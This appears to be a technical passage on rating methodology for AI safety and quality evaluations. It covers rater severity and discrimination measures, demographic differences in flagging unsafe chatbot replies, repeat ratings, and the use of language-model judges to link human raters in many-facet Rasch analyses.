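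In this invented example, three raters score 100 safe and 100 unsafe items from 0 to 4. The first gives the safe items 40 zeros, 30 ones, 20 twos and 10 threes, and the unsafe items 10 ones, 20 twos, 30 threes and 40 fours. The second scores every item one point lower than the first does, with a minimum of 0. The third uses all five scores for both sets and tends to score unsafe items only slightly higher. AUC is the same as WRA except that ties count as half a success.

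| Rater | Average score | WRA | MPA | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Higher threshold | 1.2 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Weak discrimination | 2.0 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The higher threshold nearly halves MPA, because the second rater never gives a 4 and MPA counts an unused score as zero. In a simulation by Mishra and colleagues, raters lowered only some of their scores, which hardly changed MPA but reduced WRA by creating more ties. Neither measure alone can therefore distinguish a shifted threshold from weak discrimination. The average score and AUC distinguish them better in this example, because the second rater has a lower average but almost the same AUC, while the third has the same average but a much lower AUC.

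Mishra and colleagues applied their measures to the 30 groups' ratings, with trained raters as the reference. For sexual images, women and men had the same WRA (0.66) and similar MPA (0.44 and 0.41). Since women gave higher scores on average, this again looks like a difference in threshold. Latinx raters had a lower MPA than White raters for these images (0.34 against 0.45), but almost the same WRA (0.62 against 0.64). Latinx raters separated safe from unsafe images about as well as White raters did, but their higher scores were a less reliable sign that the trained raters would call an image unsafe.

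Groups of Black raters had the lowest values on both measures when the reference was the rest of the crowd, but not when it was the trained raters. For images about bias, Black and Latinx raters were the most responsive to the trained raters' standard. A group can therefore have low responsiveness because it disagrees with the reference, so a low value does not show that its members judge poorly.

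The researchers also grouped raters in the Stanford toxicity data by religion, sexuality and age, and compared each group with the rest of the crowd. Groups for whom religion was important had lower MPA, as did LGBTQ+ groups. Raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores.

Each person saw few of the images or comments, so these group results mix the thresholds of many people. If members of a group have different thresholds, the group's pooled scores will separate safe from unsafe items less clearly, even if every member rates consistently.

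### One conversation, three explanations

Suppose ten people from each of four groups rate a conversation. Eight of the ten from group G flag it, but only one of the ten from each of the other groups does. This pattern could have three explanations.

| Explanation | How G's raters treat other conversations | What happens if they rate this one again |
|---|---|---|
| General threshold | They flag more of everything | They mostly flag it again |
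| Rater-by-item interaction | They flag about as many as other people do | They mostly flag it again |
| Careless labelling | Their flags follow no clear pattern | Many change their answers |

Ratings of other conversations can test the first explanation. The difference between 80% and 10% is 3.6 logits. If G's threshold were that much lower for everything, 97% of its members would flag a conversation that half of other people flag. If their threshold is only 0.5 logits lower on other conversations, that would lead about 15% of them to flag this one. The rest of the difference would be specific to this conversation, perhaps because they recognise a coded insult in it.

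Homan and colleagues describe a real conversation that resembles this case. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait. Sixteen of 23 Black raters (70%) called the reply unsafe, compared with 9 of 25 White raters (36%). In the model without interactions, Black raters' general readiness to flag would raise the rate only from 36% to about 41%. The other 29 points suggest that Black raters reacted to this particular conversation. However, the researchers chose it as an illustration, so its gap is probably larger than most. None of their main models has a term that lets differences between ethnic groups vary freely from one conversation to the next.

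Carelessness is unlikely to make eight people in one group agree, but it could easily make two agree. Researchers who screen for carelessness can also remove genuine minority views. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters after looking for unusually frequent disagreement, repetitive answers and odd completion times, and then checking manually. Someone who disagrees often but gives the same answers when asked again is probably not careless.

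### What repeat ratings can show

Having the same raters score some items twice separates stable opinions from random error. The random error variance is

½ × the average of (first score − second score)²,

after removing any overall change in each rater's scores. The residual variance of 0.70 in earlier examples covered both. If the average squared difference between repeats is 0.60, random error accounts for 0.30 and stable opinions for the other 0.40.

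Few papers report how consistently annotators repeat their own labels. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count of only 56 such papers among more than 80,000 in computational linguistics.

The available results vary widely. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, we would expect this rate if each choice matched a stable preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones.

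Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were much more self-consistent. They rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original, even though the responses appeared in reverse order. Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was only 0.37 for overall similarity, which means that much of their disagreement was probably stable. The study also included pairs of identical responses, which can help identify inattentive raters without penalising unusual opinions.

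Repeat ratings can also reveal a change in how people understand the task. When two annotators rescored 250 texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, but each annotator's new scores agreed less well with their own old ones. The annotators may have moved towards a shared understanding of the task, in which case it would be wrong to treat all the change as random error.

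A rater can be consistent without having understood the criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative". That person may pass every repeat test while measuring something other than what the developer intended. Asking raters to explain a few labels is a better check. Beliefs can also change, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a different answer months later may be sincere. Repeating the test sooner reduces this problem but makes raters more likely to remember their first answer.

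### Error or viewpoint?

Measurement specialists usually treat severity as irrelevant to quality, so they estimate it and subtract it.

Others object that disagreement about harm is part of what safety ratings should capture. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that labels can differ because several views are plausible, and that researchers should not discard those differences. Mishra and colleagues criticise item response models, which include Rasch models, for putting everyone's perceptions on one scale and treating the remaining differences as misfit.

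Setting average severity to zero also makes the reported rate of harm depend on whom the developer recruited, because the pool's average becomes the standard. Suppose G's threshold is 1 logit lower than everyone else's, and other people would flag a conversation 30% of the time. A rater with the pool's average threshold would flag it 32% of the time if G made up a tenth of the pool, and 41% if G made up half.

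Subtracting severity affects the conversation that only G flags less than the general arguments on either side suggest, because it removes only the part of G's response that applies to every conversation. If G's raters have ordinary thresholds elsewhere, their flags keep nearly all their weight. The danger arises when they mostly label conversations about their own group, as many annotators did in STAR. If they flag those conversations 3 logits more readily and see no others, the model will estimate a low general threshold for them, and subtracting it will remove the knowledge the developer recruited them for. G's raters should therefore also label a varied set of other conversations.

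Leaving severity in does not protect G's view either. Only 11 of the 40 raters flagged the conversation, so a majority vote would leave it unflagged. With three raters per conversation, the result depends on which three are assigned to it.

| Raters from G on a panel of three | Chance that the majority flags the conversation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 90% |

People who want to preserve disagreement therefore have good reason to object to raw scores too. Developers could put a fixed number of people from each group on every panel, but a majority vote would still hide the minority's answer.

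A third option is to model the groups and report that 80% of G and 10% of other people flagged the conversation. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a Bayesian model that estimates separate labels for subpopulations while reducing the influence of spam. Estimating these percentages for a single conversation requires many raters or strong assumptions. Even with ten people from G, the 95% interval around 80% is roughly 50% to 95%. Reporting by group also hides differences within each group, which were large in both demographic studies.

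Whether severity should be removed depends largely on the criterion raters are asked to apply. If the criterion is whether a reply breaks a written rule, a different personal threshold is an error, and training or adjustment should reduce it. If the criterion is whether members of a group G would find the reply harmful, those members' answers are the measurement, and adjusting them towards the average of the whole pool would be a mistake. Harvey and colleagues make a related distinction between annotators who do not follow the instructions, ambiguous instructions, and labels that depend on personal values.

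When comparing systems, subtracting a well-estimated general threshold for each rater is fairer than letting the result depend on which raters happened to be assigned to each system. Developers should report both raw and adjusted scores and name the population that defines the average rater. They should also examine conversations that one group consistently flags before averaging that group's answers with everyone else's. Whether such a conversation counts as unsafe is a policy decision and cannot be determined from severity estimates.

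## Experiments with language models as additional raters

A language model can rate every item in a dataset, so it shares items with every human rater, including people who share none with each other. Adding its ratings to a many-facet Rasch analysis therefore connects groups of raters that would otherwise be separate. The comparison between groups is correct only if the language model is equally severe on each group's items.

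### How a judge can link raters

Suppose rater A scores English responses, rater B scores Hindi responses, and a judge scores both sets. In the additive model, the link between A and B has three steps.

1. Subtract A's average from the judge's average for the same responses. Quality cancels, leaving ρ_A − ρ_J, the amount by which A is more severe than the judge.
2. Do the same for B, which gives ρ_B − ρ_J.
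3. Subtract one result from the other. The judge's severity cancels, leaving ρ_A − ρ_B.

If the judge's severity is ρ_J1 for English and ρ_J2 for Hindi, the last step instead gives

(ρ_A − ρ_B) − (ρ_J1 − ρ_J2).

Collecting more ratings does not reduce the error in the second bracket.

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 5.0 (rater A) | 4.2 (rater B) |
| Judge's average | 4.6 | 4.4 |
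| Human severity relative to the judge | −0.4 | 0.2 |

If the judge is equally severe in both languages, B is 0.6 points more severe than A, and the English responses are 0.2 points better than the Hindi ones. If the judge is 0.5 points harsher on Hindi, B is 1.1 points more severe than A, and the Hindi responses are 0.3 points better. The ratings fit both explanations equally well.

With 200 responses per rater and a residual variance of 0.70 for both people and the judge, the estimated severity difference between two raters has a standard error of 0.12. If the responses had been assigned at random, comparing the raters' plain averages without a judge would give a standard error of 0.11. A judge is therefore most useful when the two sets of responses may differ, but that is also when its own severity is most likely to differ between them.

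The judge's ratings also affect the estimates of item quality. If an item has one human rating and one judge rating, a Rasch model gives them equal weight. An analyst who wants to measure human opinion can use the judge's ratings only to estimate the raters' severities, then adjust the human scores for severity and leave out the judge's.

### Linking essay tests

Shared raters and tasks linked the simulated examinations in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*. In *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, Masaki Uto and Kota Aramaki tested a link between two groups that write on the same task but share no students or raters.

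1. Fit a rater model to a reference group of students, which gives each student an ability adjusted for the raters.
2. Train BERT, a small language model, to predict these abilities from the essays.
3. Use it to predict the abilities of a second group from their essays.
4. Fit the rater model separately to the human scores of the second group.
5. Shift and stretch the second group's estimates until their mean and standard deviation match those of the predictions.

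The last step replaces each ability θ with Aθ + K, where A is the ratio of the two standard deviations and K makes the means equal. It uses only the mean and standard deviation because the predictions for individual students were too inaccurate.

Thirty-eight untrained crowdworkers scored 1,805 school essays on one task, with about four raters per essay. The raters overlapped, so an analysis of the complete dataset could serve as the standard. Uto and Aramaki split the data into two groups with no students or raters in common. They made the groups differ in eight ways, three of which are in the table, and repeated each split ten times. The reference group's average ability was close to zero, and the errors shown are typical errors in the second group's estimated abilities.

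| Second group's true average | Average predicted from essays | Error with no link | Error with the essay-based link | Error with 5 shared students | Error with 10 shared students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.71 | −0.37 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| −0.32 | −0.18 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The essay-based link was about as accurate as a link through ten shared students, and more consistent. In another condition, its error in the second group's average never exceeded 0.15 across ten repetitions, while the error with ten shared students reached 0.51. But the paper acknowledges that ten shared students are a weak baseline.

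When the second group was much weaker, the essay-based link underestimated the true gap by about half, because BERT had learned from stronger essays and overestimated the weaker ones. The experiment also favoured the method, because every student wrote on the same task and every rater used the same scoring guide. A judge's severity could differ between English and Hindi responses, or between responses from two AI systems with different styles, in ways this experiment could not reveal.

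### Nine judges on a human hate-speech scale

Sachdeva and Boudol measured how much the severity of their nine language models varies with the content. They fixed the hatefulness of each comment in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and the difficulty of each criterion at values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each model's flagging threshold.

All nine judges had lower thresholds than the median human rater, so they called comments hateful more readily. The estimates ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. A threshold that was equally low for all comments would cancel out and would not bias a link.

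However, the thresholds were lower for some criteria and target groups than for others. Thirty of the 90 combinations of judge and criterion had a significant interaction, as did 82 of the 126 combinations of judge and target group. Chance alone would produce about 9 and 13 at the 10% level, the loosest the paper marks. All nine judges had especially low thresholds for the overall question about hate speech, but their thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide were generally higher than their overall thresholds would suggest. One comment told an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the judges. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the judges interpret the more extreme criteria more literally.

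The judges' thresholds also varied with the group a comment was about. Every judge had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than for comments in general, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable judges generally had higher thresholds and the less capable ones had lower ones.

Suppose one team labels comments about Muslims and another labels comments about gay people. If the judge's threshold is 0.3 logits below its usual level for the first set and 0.2 above it for the second, the link will make the first team's thresholds look 0.5 logits too high relative to the second team's. The correction will then overstate the hatefulness of comments about Muslims by 0.5 logits relative to comments about gay people. A shift of that size raises a 50% chance of being flagged to 62%.

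The error depends on how much the two sets differ:

error = sum over target groups of (share in set 1 − share in set 2) × judge's shift for that group.

If comments about Muslims make up 30% of one set and 10% of the other, a shift of 0.3 logits contributes only 0.06 logits to the difference between the sets. If both sets have the same mix, the shifts cancel.

A judge could agree closely with human raters overall and still be half a logit off for one target group. On the ten criteria, the average weighted kappa between a judge and the median human response ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the judges' ratings alone, its comment scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with those on the human scale.

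Reversing the order of the questions in the prompt significantly raised the thresholds of the four least capable judges, by 0.27 to 0.61 logits. Using one prompt for all items keeps this effect out of the link.

### An audit of essay scoring

*LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 Brazilian essays three times each. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. The author, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below, but every judge's scores had a correlation with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56.

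The interaction between judge and essay prompt accounted for only 1.0% of the variance in the Brazilian scores, a standard deviation of about 16 points, which is encouraging for linking. But this compares the judges only with one another. If all 12 had been harsher than people on one prompt, the difference would have appeared as an effect of the prompt.

Severity was much less stable across larger changes. It shifted by −0.84 to 0.42 standard deviations of the human scores between the Brazilian and English essays, depending on the judge. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones for the same essays shifted it by nearly as much.

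A judge's severity can also depend on the quality of the essay. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest. Part of this pattern is an artefact, since some essays are in the top fifth only because a person happened to overrate them. The audit avoided this problem on the English essays by grouping them by one rater's scores and comparing the judges with a second rater. On two of the four English sets, all 11 judges still became harsher relative to people as quality rose. The third set didn't show this pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Where judges are harsher on better work, a link will understate the difference between a strong group and a weak one, as happened with the BERT predictions.

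Changing the version of a judge changed its severity in all five comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than its predecessor. If the two versions had each scored a different one of the groups being linked, the whole shift would have been counted as part of the estimated difference between the human raters. One judge also became unavailable partway through the study. A team should therefore have one version rate everything within a short period. If that is impossible, the team can check for a shift by scoring the same essays with both versions. Twenty essays would probably have been enough to detect four of the five shifts in this study, but the smallest, 19 points, would have needed about 100.

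In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) compared ten language models with human experts on two types of writing task. Some models had smaller rater effects than others, so choosing the model carefully may also help.

### Separate and joint analyses

Cong and colleagues fitted separate Rasch models to eight people's ratings of news summaries and to ratings by 17 small language models. They set the average severity to zero in each analysis, so the results cannot show whether the language models were harsher than the people.

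The researchers tested whether people and language-model judges found the same summaries hard to rate. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the absolute differences between the ratings and the statistical model's predictions. The rank correlation between the two groups' averages was only 0.09, or 0.10 when both groups were analysed jointly. By this measure, factual consistency was hard to judge in 75% of summaries for the language models and 51% for people, while coherence was hard to judge in 35% for the language models and 57% for people. Absolute differences have no direction, so they do not reveal a shift in severity, but these results are a good reason to check a link separately for each criterion.

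Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describe how to analyse human and automated graders jointly. In its simplest form with several graders of each type, the model adds up a grader effect and a system effect:

φ = β₀ + β_grader + β_system.

A higher φ makes higher scores more likely, so a positive grader effect means leniency. The model draws human graders' effects from one normal distribution and automated graders' effects from another. The difference between the two distributions' means shows whether automated graders are harsher on average than human graders. Analysts can add a term for each grader–system pair to test whether a grader favours one system. They can also add a term for each grader–item pair.

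All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show what the method can estimate but not how real judges behave.

Suppose some people rate only system A's responses, others rate only system B's, and a language model judge rates both. If the judge's severity may differ between A and B, its ratings no longer connect the two groups of people, and the comparison depends on the analyst's assumptions. A joint analysis cannot by itself test whether the judge's severity changes, so some people have to rate both systems.

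### What a human-rated check sample must show

A team can draw a random sample of items from each group and have the same people rate both samples without showing them the judge's scores or the earlier human scores. The average difference between the judge's scores and these people's scores should be nearly the same in both groups.

Suppose ten people each rate 20 items from each group, so that 100 items per group have two new ratings each. With a residual variance of 0.70 for the judge and for people, and a variance of 0.06 for people's differing preferences between the groups, the standard error of the estimated shift is

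√(2 × (0.70 + 0.70/2)/100 + 2 × 0.06/10) = 0.18 points.

If only two people rated all 200 items, it would be 0.28. Even with ten people and an observed shift of zero, the judge's severity could differ between the groups by about 0.36 points in either direction. The whole confidence interval should therefore lie within a range of shifts too small to change the conclusion, such as which system is better. A result of "no significant difference" does not establish this.

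The shift should also be small for each criterion and for every feature on which the groups differ, such as language, target group, system or quality. Checking this requires items from more than one group. In the essay audit, 30 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that a constant correction could remove, but they came from the same examination as the essays being corrected.

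If the judge fails the check, the new human ratings can link the groups instead. Comparing them with one existing rating per item, drawn from large pools of raters, would estimate the difference in the groups' average severity with a standard error of about 0.20 points, which is almost as precise as the check on the judge. The judge could still help compare raters within each group, where the items are more alike.
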